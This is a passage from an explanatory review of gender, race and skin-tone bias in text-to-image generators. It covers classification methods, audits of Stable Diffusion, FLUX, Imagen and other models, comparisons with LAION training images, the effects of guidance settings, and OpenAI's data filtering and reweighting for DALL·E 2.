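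Comparing such labels with a census adds another mismatch, because people report their own race to the census, while an auditor judges a generated face by its appearance. Even if a generator reproduced the US population exactly, some of the people who call themselves Hispanic would look White to the auditor, and the audit would report a shortage of Hispanic people that did not exist. Labelling real photographs of the reference population with the same classifier would reduce the problem.

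Classifying gender raises similar objections. Wan and colleagues cite the arguments that appearance alone should not determine someone's gender and that current classifiers fail to represent transgender people. All seven detectors in the comparison by Lyu and colleagues recognise only men and women. One alternative in the survey by Wan and colleagues is to count visible items such as trousers, which avoids assigning a gender but no longer gives a group share.

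Skin tone seems more objective because software can measure colour, but many auditors still sort faces into types. The six-type Fitzpatrick scale was designed to describe how skin reacts to the sun, so it distinguishes light tones better than dark ones. The ten-tone Monk scale covers dark skin more evenly. Mucher and colleagues found neighbouring Monk tones hard to separate by colour sampling, so they used continuous measurements instead. Their software finds the skin in each picture, averages its colour and converts the result to CIELAB, a colour system with one number for lightness (L*, from 0 to 100), one for red against green and one for yellow against blue. Equal distances in CIELAB are meant to represent roughly equal visible differences in colour.

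Skin tone and race labels measure different things. Among faces that Gemini labelled Black, average lightness ranged from 31.5 to 50.1 across models, a difference that a count of Black faces does not capture.

Balestri notes that lighting and background can shift a face's apparent skin tone by more than one step on the Monk scale. His software evens out the contrast, uses the brightest part of the background to correct the colour of the light, masks the eyes, lips and eyebrows, and takes the dominant colours of what remains. It then finds the nearest tone on the Monk, Fitzpatrick and PERLA scales. He gives two distance formulas for this last step, and they may select different tones.

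The corrections cannot remove make-up. Balestri observed that the women in his images often wore blush, which made their measured skin redder and darker, while flatter and cooler light made the men look paler. For the prompt "a person", the average skin tone differed between his two generators by about 1.6 steps on the Monk scale. One generator showed almost only women and the other mostly men, so some of the difference could come from cosmetics and lighting rather than from the skin tones the models depict.

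## What audits of released generators found

Soon after Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues used it to generate 100 faces for each of ten jobs, as reported in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022). An image model classified 99 per cent of the software developers as white, although only 56 per cent of US software developers identify as white, and it classified every flight attendant as female. The team looked for striking cases, and some of the ten jobs already have large imbalances in the US workforce. The results show that extreme skews occur, but they are weak evidence of how common such skews are.

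In 2023, Sasha Luccioni and colleagues extended the work to about 150 jobs and several generators. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, summarise the result as pervasive male and white dominance.

More recent audits cover newer models, many more images, and prompts unrelated to jobs. They often use the term "amplification" when the pictures are more skewed than the workforce, although none of them measured the models' training images.

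### People at work

*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these audits. The team wrote 3,217 gender-neutral prompts covering 1,405 everyday activities, 737 places, 500 objects and all 575 occupations on a US government list. Each prompt had five versions, beginning with "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague". The team generated 40 images per version with each of five models, two from the FLUX family and three from the Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 series, making 3.2 million images in total.

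Their software cropped each picture to the people in it, so that a kitchen or a building site in the background could not influence the label. A vision-language model then classified each person's gender, and it matched the human label on all but one of 229 test photographs. The team discarded images with no person, no clear gender, or both men and women, which left 2,293,295 images.

Occupations gave the most extreme results. Averaged over the five models, women made up about 96 per cent of the people shown in nursing jobs and 90 per cent in veterinary jobs, but only 1 per cent in construction and close to none among installers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the actual share of women for 365 of the occupations, of which 187 are majority male and 178 majority female. The table, recalculated from the team's figures, gives the percentage of occupations in which the models enlarged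 the existing majority.

| Model | Male-majority jobs with a larger male share | Female-majority jobs with a larger female share |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 86% | 61% |
| FLUX Schnell | 88% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

The figures suggest that the models both exaggerate existing majorities and add men regardless of which group is the majority, with a stronger lean towards men in the two Medium models. If the models only exaggerated majorities, both columns would be close to 100 per cent, whereas if they only added men, the right-hand column would be close to zero. The comparison counts a change of one percentage point the same as a change of forty, so it measures how widespread the exaggeration is but not how large.

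Some jobs don't fit either pattern. About 40 per cent of US dentists are women, yet three of the five models showed women in at least 70 per cent of their pictures of dentists.

Gupta and Brown tested fewer jobs but covered four generations of one model family: Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, XL (SDXL) and 3 Medium. They chose ten traditionally male jobs and ten traditionally female ones, worded the prompt for each job in five ways, and made 20 images per wording on each model, or 8,000 in all. DeepFace, an open-source face classifier, labelled 76.4 per cent of the people as men. Women average about 50 per cent of the US workforce across the same 20 jobs, nearly 27 percentage points more than their share in the images. Even in the traditionally female jobs, 57.6 per cent of the images showed men.

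Women make up 48 per cent of US scientists, but only 1 to 18 per cent of the generated ones, depending on the model. The official category is broad and includes both physicists, about 20 per cent of whom are women, and psychologists, about 75 per cent of whom are. Still, every model's share of women was below even the figure for physicists.

The reference figure for "cleaner" is less certain because the word could mean a janitor, a job in which about 29 per cent of workers are women, or a housekeeping cleaner, where the figure is about 89 per cent. Gupta and Brown used a combined figure of 46 per cent. The models showed 8 to 20 per cent women, which is below all three figures, but the shortfall could be from 9 to 81 percentage points.

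The two audits give very different figures for some jobs. Women made up between 58 and 65 per cent of the nurses in Gupta and Brown's audit, but 96 per cent of the people in nursing jobs in the larger audit by Girrbach and colleagues. Gupta and Brown found that at most 55 per cent of social workers were women, while the larger audit found 90 per cent for a group of social jobs. Sampling error is far too small to explain these gaps. The audits used different prompts and mostly different models, but labelling may also have contributed. Gupta and Brown ran DeepFace with a setting that lets it return a label even when it finds no face. One of them checked 50 labels by hand and agreed with 48, which is compatible with a true error rate between 0.5 and 14 per cent. If DeepFace mistakes women for men more often than the reverse, their figure of 76.4 per cent men is too high.

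### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown mainly asked whether newer models are fairer. The table shows their results as the average amount by which women's share of the images falls below their share of the workforce, given separately for the two kinds of job. The figures for traditionally male jobs are calculated from the overall averages they report.

| Model | Share of men | Average distance from 50% | Women's shortfall, traditionally male jobs | Women's shortfall, traditionally female jobs |
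|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | 13.1 points | 41.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | 15.4 points | 39.8 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | 16.5 points | 45.9 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | 14.8 points | 26.0 points |

SDXL was the most skewed model on every measure, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium partly reversed the skew. Nearly all of the improvement was in traditionally female jobs, where the share of women rose from 34.5 per cent in SDXL to 54.8 per cent in 3 Medium. Women rose from 17 per cent of teachers in Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 55 per cent in 3 Medium, and from 22 to 55 per cent of social workers. In traditionally male jobs, women still made up only about 5 per cent of the people shown. The share of men among pilots rose from 80–88 per cent in the earlier models to 98 per cent, compared with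 91 per cent in the workforce.

Whether the newest model improves on the oldest depends on the measure. The share of women in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's images is much closer to the workforce figure than in 1.5's, but the two models are about equally far from 50 per cent. For example, 95 per cent of preschool teachers are women, so a model that shows more women in that job can move closer to the workforce figure but further from parity.

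Gupta and Brown also conclude that newer models are more sensitive to wording. The standard deviation of the male share across the five wordings rose from 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. But with only 20 images per wording, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 11 points for a job whose true male share is 50 per cent, and about 5 points for one at 95 per cent. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is closer to an even split in traditionally female jobs, so its standard deviation would be higher even if it were no more sensitive to wording.

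The comparison between generations has a more basic weakness. Gupta and Brown ran all four models at 512 × 512 pixels, but Stability AI designed SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium for 1024 × 1024, so SDXL's poor result may be partly due to the wrong image size. They also used a guidance scale of 7.5 throughout, although the same scale does not affect every model equally. Finally, they reused the same 20 random starting points for every prompt, so the 100 images for each job are less independent than their margin of ±9.8 points requires.

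These problems make the ranking of the four models less certain than the general finding that women are underrepresented. Girrbach and colleagues used each developer's recommended settings and also found no clear advantage for larger models.

In a small test by Gupta and Brown, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 was less skewed towards men than the four Stable Diffusion models. Men made up about 70 per cent of the people it showed across five jobs, compared with 84 per cent for the Stable Diffusion models. But Gupta and Brown picked these jobs after seeing where the Stable Diffusion models were most stereotyped, which biases the comparison in favour of any model added later. They also made only 20 images per job, using a single prompt wording.

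### Prompts that name no job

Audits of occupations exaggerate how lopsided a generator's pictures of people are in general. For prompts that combined a person with an object, Girrbach and colleagues found that the share of women clustered around 40 per cent, with few prompts near either extreme. Activities were more divided by gender. Women made up 88 per cent of people shown caring for babies and 85 per cent of those doing crafts, but 9 per cent of those playing computer games and 3 per cent of those mowing lawns. Men dominated pictures set in most places, and the main exceptions were schools, childcare settings, student accommodation and shops.

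The split extended to housework and money. Women appeared in 68 per cent of the pictures of laundry and 66 per cent of those of dishwashing, but in only 34 per cent of those of ordinary work and 24 per cent of those of people making or worrying about money. The order of the prompts, from most male to most female, was much the same across the five models.

Official statistics record who works as a nurse, but not who mows lawns or worries about money, so Girrbach and colleagues only suggest that the models exaggerate real differences here too. For housework, they drew on older research into how couples divide chores. That research lists making beds and vacuuming as shared tasks, but the FLUX models mostly showed women making beds, and the Stable Diffusion models mostly showed women vacuuming.

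Balestri left out the activity as well. In four prompts, he asked for "a human being", "a person", "an individual" or "someone", each followed by the word "photorealistic". He tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, as available in late January 2026. He too used DeepFace for the labels.

| Prompt | Women, GPT Image 1.5 | Women, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% |
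| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% |
| All four | 29.4% | 93.7% |

Across all 3,200 images, 61.5 per cent showed women, but this mild overall skew is the average of two strong and opposite ones. Even within GPT Image 1.5, the majority switched from men to women when the prompt changed to "someone".

In three studies, prompts using "an individual" produced fewer women than prompts using "a person". Balestri found this in both generators tested, and Teo and colleagues had earlier found it in Stable Diffusion faces they labelled by hand. Girrbach and colleagues found a much weaker tendency in the same direction in their five models.

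Freely available models also vary widely in how they depict "a person". In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) prompted four Western and four Chinese models for a photorealistic, front-facing portrait of a person and kept 1,000 faces from each. Women made up 95 per cent of the faces from Nvidia's SANA 1.5 and 82 per cent of those from Tencent's Hunyuan-DiT, but only 3 per cent from Proteus, a community-made model. Two Chinese models, Kolors and Wan2.1, were close to gender balance. Models from the same region differed from one another much more than the Western and Chinese averages did.

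Kolors produced gender-balanced images only when prompted in English. When Wei and colleagues used an equally neutral prompt in Chinese, the share of women in its images fell from 46.2 to 0.3 per cent. The other three Chinese models showed no comparable drop.

Adding an emotion to the prompt also changed who appeared. Averaged over the eight models, people aged 20 to 39 made up 80 per cent of the faces for the neutral prompt but 40 per cent for "an angry person", while the share of men rose. Men dominate most of the pictures of work, but these results show that the male default does not hold for every generator, language and phrase.

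### Race and skin tone

In Balestri's audit, DeepFace classified 96.9 per cent of the faces from GPT Image 1.5 and 95.9 per cent of those from Gemini as white. It classified none of Gemini's 1,600 faces as Black or Asian. With a sample that large, the share of faces DeepFace would assign to either group for these prompts is probably below 0.25 per cent.

The two sets of "white" faces differed in skin tone, however. For the prompt "a person", 94 per cent of the faces from GPT Image 1.5 had one of the two lightest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, compared with 28 per cent of those from Gemini, most of which had the third type. Make-up and lighting may explain some of this difference, but people might not have called all of these faces white.

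The same classifier classified 59.1 per cent of the people in Gupta and Brown's pictures of jobs as white. The share rose slightly from 56.7 per cent in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 62.0 per cent in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Gupta and Brown did not compare these figures with the racial makeup of each occupation.

Wei and colleagues compared generated faces with the world population, which they estimate is about 11 per cent white. Proteus, SANA 1.5 and Kolors produced more than 80 per cent white faces. The excess in some Western models is much smaller when measured against the populations of Europe and the United States, but those populations don't explain the excess in Kolors, which comes from a Chinese company. Hunyuan-DiT was the only Chinese model to show mostly Asian faces, at about 90 per cent.

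Counting race and gender separately can hide the absence of people who belong to two underrepresented groups, or to one such group and a common one. Wei and colleagues estimate that Black women under 40 would make up 5.3 per cent of faces drawn from the world population. They averaged 1.3 per cent across the eight models, and four models never showed them because they showed almost no Black people at all. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, by contrast, 13.9 per cent of faces were Black, 17.2 per cent were female and 97.4 per cent were young. If these traits were independent, young Black women would make up 2.3 per cent of its faces, but they made up only 0.6 per cent, so its few women were disproportionately not Black. Wei and colleagues see the same pattern in FLUX Schnell and Alibaba's Qwen-Image, but the differences there are small enough for chance to explain.

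Mucher and colleagues made the most detailed comparison with census data. For each racial group, they chose US jobs, places and surnames in which that group is well represented. This is a harder test than prompting for "a person", because the generator has to change the mix of faces from one prompt to the next. The table gives the average total variation distance from the census.

| Model | All prompts | Jobs | Places | Surnames |
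|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX Schnell | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.299 | 0.302 |
| Google's Imagen 4 Fast | 0.312 | 0.313 | 0.325 | 0.299 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.452 | 0.420 | 0.412 | 0.523 |

On average, about 31 of every 100 images from the first two models, and 45 from the third, would have to show someone of another race to match the census. The models did best with surnames that point clearly to one origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, for which all three models had distances below 0.1.

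All three models consistently showed too few Black people. Imagen 4 Fast was the worst, with 172 Black faces in 15,000 images, or about 1 per cent. It fell short on every prompt for which the Black census share was above 5 per cent. Its largest gaps were on prompts naming places or surnames with a Black share of more than 40 per cent, such as "A person from Baltimore".

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo matched the census least closely. It showed too few white and Hispanic people and too many Asian people, including among chief executives and actors. Yet it had the widest range of skin tones of the generators audited, and the darkest on average, including among the faces labelled Black.

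The results for Hispanic people are much less reliable than those for Black people, because the two human raters and Gemini, the automatic classifier, agreed only weakly on the Hispanic label. Gemini tended to label faces as Hispanic when the human raters labelled them White. The apparent excess of Hispanic people in Imagen 4 Fast's pictures of places may therefore come partly from the labelling, and its excess of White people may be larger than reported. In 92 per cent of the disagreements over the Hispanic label, the alternative was White or Asian, so these disagreements can explain little of the shortage of Black people.

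Black people also looked more alike than members of other groups in all three models. The effect was strongest in FLUX Schnell, which otherwise produced the most varied faces. In Imagen 4 Fast, the average similarity between faces in the darkest skin-tone band was 0.405, compared with 0.183 in the next lighter band, though only 40 images fell into the darkest band. These models show Black people too rarely and, unless the effect comes from the network that measures similarity, with too little variety.

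### The guidance settings behind the results

None of these teams varied the guidance scale within a model. Gupta and Brown and Girrbach and colleagues give the scales that they used:

| Audit | Model | Guidance scale |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Brown | all four Stable Diffusion models | 7.5 |
| Girrbach and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 7.0 |
| Girrbach and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 4.5 |
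| Girrbach and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX | 3.5 |
| Girrbach and colleagues | FLUX Schnell | off (set to 0) |

FLUX Schnell applies no guidance when its guidance setting is 0, but it still uses the prompt, making a single prediction with it at each of its four steps. In the standard formula, however, w = 0 would mean that the model ignores the prompt.

FLUX Schnell uses no guidance at generation time, yet it enlarged the male majority in 88 per cent of male-majority jobs, the highest figure of the five generators. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which ran at the highest guidance scale, enlarged it in 82 per cent. A strong skew can therefore appear without guidance at generation time. Guidance may still have contributed, because FLUX Schnell is a distilled model, trained to imitate a slower one. If the slower model used guided sampling, FLUX Schnell may have learned the effect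 during training.

The order of the five models does not isolate the effect of guidance either, because the models differ in training data, size and design. Girrbach and colleagues also added "a high-quality picture of" to the prompts for the Stable Diffusion models only, and generated the main FLUX model's images at half the width and height of the others.

The same uncertainty affects the census comparison, for which Mucher and colleagues chose the fast, cheap version of each model. FLUX Schnell normally runs without guidance, and Stability AI's example code for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, another distilled model, also sets the guidance scale to 0. Imagen 4 Fast runs on Google's servers, where outsiders cannot inspect the sampler. The differences between these three models therefore can't be attributed to a user's choice of guidance scale.

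Outsiders know even less about the two commercial generators, which Balestri treats as black boxes. He suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a shortage of women, while OpenAI's model may have stayed closer to the imbalances of the web. His images are equally consistent with differences in training pictures, hidden prompt rewriting or sampler settings.

Kim and colleagues split a gap into model bias and guidance bias, which requires knowing a group's share at a reference guidance scale as well as at the scale in use. Gupta and Brown measured 81 per cent men for SDXL at a scale of 7.5. Their data do not show what the share would have been without guidance; it could have been 65, 81 or even 90 per cent.

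## Stable Diffusion compared with its own training images

Testing for bias amplification requires a generator's training images, which most developers keep private. The early versions of Stable Diffusion, however, learned from parts of LAION-5B, a public list of captions with links to pictures on the web, so researchers can search the captions for an occupation and download the matching pictures. According to *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), Pinterest supplied more of the training data than any other site, and blogs hosted by WordPress supplied about 6.8 per cent. Some links stop working over time, but most of the data remained available for years. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues recovered about 91 per cent of a smaller, earlier LAION collection in September 2022.

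### Women in 62 jobs

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, used this access to test whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 exaggerate the gender skew in their training images. They chose 62 occupations, including some that lean male in the training data (such as engineer and chief executive), some that are fairly balanced (attorney and journalist) and some that lean female (dietitian and receptionist). For each occupation they used four prompts, which described a photo of the person's face, a portrait photo, a photo of the person smiling and a photo of the person at work. They generated 500 images for each occupation and prompt, or 124,000 per model.

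To collect training images, the team searched the English captions in LAION-5B for the name of each job and drew 500 examples at random. They ran both the training and generated images through a face detector, removed those without exactly one face, and used CLIP to label the rest as male or female. They kept only images whose label had a CLIP probability of at least 0.9.

They measured amplification as the change in distance from an even split:

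A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated images, and T is the percentage in the training images. If women make up 25 per cent of the engineers in the training images and 10 per cent of the generated ones, A is 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. The team left out jobs that leaned male in one set and female in the other.

In this first comparison, Stable Diffusion 1.4 amplified the skew by an average of 12.57 points, and version 1.5 by 12.07. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the model's images are considerably more skewed than the images it was trained on.

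### Captions that state the gender

This comparison is flawed because the prompts never state a gender, while some of the training captions do. Women appear in 25 per cent of the training images whose captions mention an engineer, but the figure is 40 per cent where the caption also states the person's gender and 10 per cent where it does not. The generated engineers were 10 per cent women, the same share as in the training images whose captions state no gender.

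Caption writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68 per cent of captions for female mechanics state the person's gender, compared with 30 per cent for male mechanics. Across all the jobs, 59.5 per cent of captions state gender. The more women a job has in the training images, the less often its captions say that someone is a woman, though the correlation is moderate (−0.46).

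The following example uses real caption rates but invented numbers of mechanics to show how this creates apparent amplification. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 pictures of mechanics, 200 of which show women.

| Captions | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender stated | 136 | 240 | 36% |
| Gender not stated | 64 | 560 | 10% |
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |

Now suppose that a model has learned these pictures perfectly. Asked for "a photo of a mechanic", it shows women 10 per cent of the time, because that is their share among the pictures with plain captions. How much amplification an auditor finds in this model depends on the prompts and the reference pictures. An auditor who compares the 10 per cent with the share of women in all 1,000 training pictures finds 10 points of amplification, while one who uses only the pictures with plain captions as the reference finds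 none. A third auditor, who enters all 1,000 captions as prompts, gets 200 pictures of women and also finds none.

Captions and prompts differ in more than gender words. A caption may describe an athlete as muscular and bearded, which implies a man without using the word. It may also use a job title in a different sense from the prompt. The training captions for "president" include the heads of a business association, a cricket board and Planned Parenthood, whereas the short prompt mostly produces national leaders, often American ones. Comparing the training images with the generated ones therefore partly compares different jobs.

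### How far the corrections shrink the gap

Seshadri and colleagues compared the same generated images with different sets of training images. One correction removes training images whose captions indicate gender, including through a first name. The software they used for names probably works less well on non-Western ones, so some of the remaining captions may still reveal the person's gender.

The other correction selects the 500 captions whose wording is closest to the prompt for each job. The team measured closeness with Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns sentences into embeddings. They avoided CLIP because Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, whose biases could have influenced the selection. The average similarity between captions and prompts rose from 0.385 to 0.704. For "president", the selected captions mostly describe official portraits of world leaders, which is also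 what the prompt produces.

| Training images used as the reference | Amplification, version 1.4 | Amplification, version 1.5 | Reduction, version 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any caption that mentions the job | 12.57 points | 12.07 points | – |
| Captions that state no gender | 8.66 points | 7.97 points | 31% |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 points | 6.01 points | 46% |
| Both corrections together | 4.35 points | 3.59 points | 65% |

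The team then removed the mismatch altogether by generating ten images from each of the original training captions. Amplification fell to 0.68 points. This figure is misleadingly low because more than half of the captions state the gender, and the model followed those 98.4 per cent of the time. For the captions that state no gender, amplification was 2.05 points. Both results are small but statistically distinguishable from zero. They are also close to a best case, since the model was trained on these captions and their images.

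For ordinary prompts, the amplification that remains after both corrections depends on the wording. In version 1.4, it was 1.11 points for the face prompt and 3.06 for the smiling prompt, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. It was 4.05 points for people at work and 8.72 for the portrait prompt, and these two results are unlikely to be due to chance. The portrait prompt had the highest amplification before the corrections, at 17.57 points, and they removed only about half of it.

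The 65 per cent reduction is less certain than the direction of the effect. Any selection that makes the training images of engineers more male will reduce the measured amplification, whether or not it makes the comparison fairer. Training images selected by wording do look more like the generated ones, which is the best evidence that the comparison is fairer, but their average similarity rose by only 13 per cent. The team also excluded jobs that leaned male in the training images and female in the output, or the reverse. A job's lean can change with the set of training images, so the rows of the table may average over slightly different jobs.

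The corrections also don't change the images a user gets. The prompt "engineer" still produces 10 per cent women, although women make up 25 per cent of the model's training pictures of engineers. The study shows that much of this gap comes from how captions are worded, and that the model can still generate women if the prompt asks for them. Seshadri and colleagues therefore suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people type.

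### The audit of 1.8 million training images

*Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2024) compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same collection but ignored the captions. For each of about 150 occupations, the researchers used CLIP to measure how well every picture matched a text such as "A photo of the face of a firefighter", and kept those above a fixed similarity threshold. This gave them 1.83 million training images, about 12,000 per occupation. They generated 250 images per occupation from the same texts and labelled both sets with the face classifier FairFace.

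The generated images were further from an even split than the training images in 56 per cent of the jobs and closer to it in 22 per cent. In the remaining 22 per cent, the two sets differed by no more than four points, which the team counted as a faithful reflection. Coaches, for instance, had about the same skew in both sets, while designers were more balanced in the generated images.

With 250 images per job, chance alone would often move a share by more than four points. For a job with 30 per cent women, this would happen about one time in six even if the model matched the proportions in its training data exactly. But chance would push about as many jobs towards balance as away from it, and the audit found that roughly 84 jobs were more skewed than in the training images and 33 were less skewed. The model therefore tends to be more skewed than this set of training images.

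This may not be amplification by the model, because the set has the same flaw as the first comparison by Seshadri and colleagues. A photograph captioned "female firefighter" counts towards the share of women, although the prompt says only "firefighter". CLIP's associations may distort the reference in the opposite direction. If CLIP scores pictures of men as better matches for "firefighter", the selected images will contain too few women, and the audit will understate amplification. Friedrich and colleagues set a low threshold to limit this problem but could not rule it out. The method also handled ambiguous words poorly. For example, a search for the face of a dishwasher mainly returned kitchen appliances.

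The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that Stable Diffusion's output is more skewed than a broad selection of its training images, but only Seshadri and colleagues also narrowed the selection to images with comparable captions.

### Data, text encoder and output

Friedrich and colleagues also audited the parts of the system separately. In the training images, women were less common in science and engineering and more common in the arts and caregiving, so a stereotyped pattern exists before training.

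The team ran an association test on CLIP to measure whether its embeddings of pictures of men lie closer than those of pictures of women to its embeddings of pictures of a given subject, such as science. Pictures of men were closer to science, engineering and careers, and pictures of women to the arts, caregiving and family. The effect sizes were between 0.57 and 0.63 standard deviations, which is usually considered moderate. They rose to between 0.99 and 1.57 when the test compared white men with Black women, but these figures come from only three pictures per group, and one of the three results was not statistically significant.

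This test provides little evidence about how much CLIP contributes to the generated skew, because it examines how CLIP represents images, whereas Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder. OpenAI trained the image and text encoders to produce matching representations, so the text encoder probably has similar associations, but the test does not measure them. Seshadri and colleagues could not separate the text encoder's contribution either, partly because CLIP's training data is private. One way to isolate that contribution would be to train the same generator on the same images with a different text encoder.

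Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the shift between training images and output to a single component. They attribute it to the interaction of the training data, the training objective and CLIP's representations. They do not mention guidance as a factor, although they used it to generate every image.

Their method for reducing the gap rules out the explanation that the trained model cannot produce the people missing from its ordinary output, at least when the missing group is women or men. Without retraining the model, they added another guidance term that pushed each image towards "female person" or "male person" at random. The median share of women then came within four percentage points of 50 per cent for both the mostly male and the mostly female jobs.

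### How well the data predicts the output

Both studies labelled only the training images for chosen occupations. In 2025, Girrbach and colleagues labelled almost 200 million people in LAION-400M, the largest such effort for any public image collection of this kind. Software found each person in a picture, and a specially trained classifier assigned a perceived gender. Two people checked a sample of 648 images and found that the classifier never confused men with women, though it sometimes assigned a gender when they considered the picture unclear. It labelled about 42 per cent of the people as men and 35 per cent as women. The rest were unclear or in crops that contained both.

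The team then compared these data with images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 for a large set of words for people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated the share of women among the training images whose captions contained it and aimed for 100 usable generated images. A straight line fitted to the training shares accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in the generated shares for version 1.1 and 63 per cent for version 1.4. Curved fits accounted for only one to three percentage points more.

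Girrbach and colleagues describe this as predicting 60 to 70 per cent of the models' gender bias. The figure measures how well the training data predicts which words produce more women than others, not how much of a representation gap the data causes. Suppose the shares of women for three jobs are 30, 50 and 70 per cent in the training data, and 10, 50 and 90 per cent in the generated images. A straight line would predict the generated shares perfectly, even though the model has amplified the skew by 20 points in two of the three jobs.

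The unexplained third does not measure amplification either. The team did not separate captions that state a gender from those that do not, so the mismatch Seshadri and colleagues identified may account for part of it. Stable Diffusion was also trained on subsets of LAION-5B, not LAION-400M, and the comparison assumes the two collections are similar. Other possible causes include associations spreading between words that often occur together, and distortions added by the model or the sampler.

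The same analysis was inconclusive for race because too few images captioned with the tested words showed people who were not white. The evidence comparing Stable Diffusion with its own training images is therefore almost entirely about gender. It cannot show whether the shortage of Black faces in newer models begins in the data or arises later.

### What the comparison leaves open about guidance

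Roos and colleagues, who later studied the sampler, accept that the caption mismatch explains much of the measured amplification but note that it does not explain all of it. They expected stronger guidance to increase amplification, because guidance steers images towards typical members of a class, who usually belong to the majority.

The comparison by Seshadri and colleagues cannot test this, because all their images come from one guidance setting. The 4.35 points left after both corrections combine model bias and guidance bias in unknown proportions, so a small remainder doesn't prove that guidance has a small effect. For example, if the unguided output were 5 points closer to balance than the matching training images, guidance would have to add 9.35 points to produce the same result.

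With training captions that state no gender as prompts, amplification was only 2.05 points. Guidance at that setting therefore does not strongly favour the majority for every kind of prompt, unless an opposite error in the model hides the effect. Long captions leave less for the model to fill in, so guidance may have a larger effect on prompts like "a photo of an engineer", which leave the person's appearance almost entirely open.

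To separate the two biases, someone would have to generate unguided images from the same prompts and compare them with the same matched training images. Roos and colleagues varied the sampler settings but had no estimate of each group's share of the training images.

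## How OpenAI and Google changed who their generators show

Researchers could compare Stable Diffusion with its training images because both are public. OpenAI and Google keep the training images and weights of their main generators private, but they have described changes that affected who appears in the generated images. Most of these changes act on the training data or the prompt, so they can shift a group's share of the images even if the guidance scale stays the same.

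### DALL·E 2's training filters

OpenAI began a limited preview of DALL·E 2 in April 2022. It had trained the model on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, after removing violent and sexual ones. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company trained a classifier for each category and set the thresholds to catch nearly everything objectionable, even though this meant removing many harmless images. The filters removed about 5 per cent of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's content policy.

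To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of its earlier model GLIDE with identical settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model showed more men than women, and the filtered model showed almost only men. OpenAI suggests this happened because the web contains more sexualised pictures of women than of men, and the classifiers may also have flagged women too readily.

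The filters examined only the images, but OpenAI could measure their effect on the captions by counting words before and after filtering. The word "woman" became 14 per cent less frequent and "man" 6 per cent less frequent. Losses at those rates would change the balance between women and men only slightly. If women had made up 30 per cent of the pictures for some job, they would make up about 28 per cent after filtering. The filters may have removed pictures of female executives at a much higher rate than pictures of women in general, or training and sampling may have magnified a small shift in the data. OpenAI reports neither image counts nor a guidance scale for the "ceo" test, so its results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

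OpenAI corrected the shift by giving each remaining image a weight in training. It trained another classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and used

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

OpenAI illustrates the idea with a dataset of half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 75 per cent of the dogs and 50 per cent of the cats, which leaves one third dogs and two thirds cats. A classifier that sees equal numbers of images from both datasets should give a dog image a 0.6 probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset, because dogs make up one half of that dataset and one third of the filtered one. The dog's weight is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The same calculation gives a cat a weight of 0.75. Each dog then counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the even split.

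The company deliberately used a weak classifier, a simple layer on top of a small CLIP model. A stronger one might have learned to reproduce the filter's decisions on individual images instead of recognising the broad kinds of picture that the filter had made rarer.

After OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, its pictures came much closer to those of the unfiltered model on the examples that had revealed the problem. In the weighted captions, "woman" was 1 per cent less frequent than in the unfiltered data and "man" 1 per cent more frequent. (OpenAI's sentence lists the two words in the opposite order, but the earlier figures beside them indicate this reading.)

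The two GLIDE models differed only in their training data, so the comparison is good evidence that filtering can reduce the number of women in the output, although OpenAI did not publish each group's share of the images. Reweighting aimed only to undo the filter's effect and left in place the unfiltered model's tendency to show chief executives as men. It also gives the remaining training images more weight without restoring the deleted ones, so a group could regain its share while losing some of its variety.

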